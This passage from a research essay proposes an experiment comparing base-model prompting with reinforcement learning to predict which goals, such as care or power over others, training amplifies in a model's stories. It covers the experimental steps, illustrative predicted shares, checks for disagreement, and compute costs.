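Evidence from Gemini, Google's family of assistants, also favours an early origin. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning on sample replies together, rather than from reinforcement learning. This surprised them, and they warn against assuming the same of other models. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* adds that filtering out sample replies with an undesirable trait often fails to remove the trait from the model. The trait may already have been in the pretrained model, though the remaining replies could also teach it indirectly.

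In all these studies, preference training tends to leave much of the model's starting point in place, and most of the change it does cause comes early. Christian and colleagues emphasise pretraining as the source of that starting point, whereas Bhatia and colleagues show that training the same base model on different sample replies can give it quite different opinions. Both could be right, because sample replies may determine a model's opinions on immigration without changing preferences they rarely touch on, such as freedom over love. Either way, prompting the base model could fail to predict an assistant's goals because training on sample replies changed them before preference training began. A direct comparison of prompting and feedback should therefore leave out the training on sample replies.

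### A joint experiment

The following design applies both methods to one base model. The numbers of openings and runs are suggestions.

1. Choose a checkpoint from before midtraining and a list of goals, such as care for others, self-advancement and power over others.
2. Use a trial batch to find 100 story openings after which every goal sometimes appears. Dropping openings would bias an estimate of the prior, but here the aim is to compare two methods on the same openings.
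3. Sample 100 new completions of each opening at temperature 1 and label the goals.
4. For each goal, find a control feature with a similar share that a program can count. Perhaps 10% of stories mention rain, 30% mention a window and 60% contain speech.
5. Calculate the shares that ideal training would produce, and publish them with the labelling rules and the criterion for agreement.
6. Train fresh copies of the base model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for one goal or one control feature and 0 otherwise. Use three KL weights and five random seeds for each.
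7. Label stories from the trained models, using both the original openings and 100 new ones.

Using many openings rather than many completions matters less here, because both methods use the same openings and the choice affects them equally. With 10,000 completions, the standard error on a 10% share is about 0.3 percentage points.

If the invented shares of 60, 30 and 10% held after every opening, the published predictions would be:

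| KL weight b | Care, when rewarded | Self-advancement, when rewarded | Power, when rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 71% | 41% | 15% |
| 1 | 80% | 54% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 76% | 45% |

In a real study, the researcher would calculate the prediction for each opening and average the results. The percentages rise by very different amounts, but the log-odds of the rewarded goal rise by exactly 1/b in every row.

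Real runs will probably fall short of this, especially for rare goals, so each goal needs a control with a similar starting share. If stories about power and stories about rain both start at 10%, receive the same reward and rise equally, the power goal is no easier or harder to train than expected from its starting share. A reasonable criterion for agreement is a 95% interval for the difference in log-odds that lies between −0.3 and 0.3, meaning the odds differ by a factor of at most 1.35.

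The reward should not come from a model built on the same base model, because Christian and colleagues found shared preferences among models with a common base. A judge from another model family, checked against human labels, is safer. Researchers should also measure how far each model has moved from its starting point, because DPO's β setting can be a poor guide. In theory, a smaller β weakens the KL penalty and so allows more movement, but Bhatia and colleagues report that smaller values kept their models closer to the start.

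These are the likeliest explanations for each result, with a check for each:

| Result | Possible explanation | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals rise as much as their controls | Training selected stories the base model already wrote | Compare features nobody rewarded with the base model's stories about that goal |
| | The judge happens to favour the goals that are common in the base model | Repeat some runs with a different judge or human labels |
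| A goal that prompting found rare rises more than its control | Prompting undercounted it | Have people relabel a sample of the base model's stories |
| | The judge rewards something else in those stories, such as suspense | Have people label trained stories that the judge accepted |
| | The network can learn this goal unusually easily | Train on two other goals with the same starting share |
| A goal that prompting found common rises less than its control | Prompting overcounted it, perhaps by counting what characters say they want | Relabel by what the characters do |
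| | The judge misses many stories about it, so training rewards them inconsistently | Have people label stories that the judge rejected |

If none of the checks on the labels or the judge explains a disagreement, the prompting estimate would still correctly measure how often the base model's characters have each goal, but it would poorly predict what feedback would do.

The last step uses new openings to test how far a goal spreads beyond the openings used in training. The formula doesn't cover this spread, and if the two methods agree only on the original openings, prompting can't predict it either.

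### What each method costs

The prompting half of the comparison needs 10,000 stories of 200 tokens each. A model with a few billion parameters can probably write these 2 million tokens in under an hour on one modern GPU. Labelling the stories takes more work, though a judge can do most of it.

The feedback half needs 90 runs, covering three goals and three controls, each with three KL weights and five seeds. If each run rewards 50,000 stories, the models write 4.5 million in total, 450 times as many as in the prompting half, and the judge has to label 2.25 million of them. Bhatia and colleagues used four high-end GPUs at a time for their 3- and 4-billion-parameter models and eight for the 8-billion ones. If each run took four GPUs for six hours, the 90 runs would use 2,160 GPU-hours.

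A pilot with only the most common and the rarest goal, their two controls, two KL weights and three seeds would take 24 runs, about a quarter of the compute. It could detect a large disagreement but might miss a small one. Shorter runs would save more compute, and the politeness study suggests that they would still capture much of the change, as long as the controls stop at the same point.
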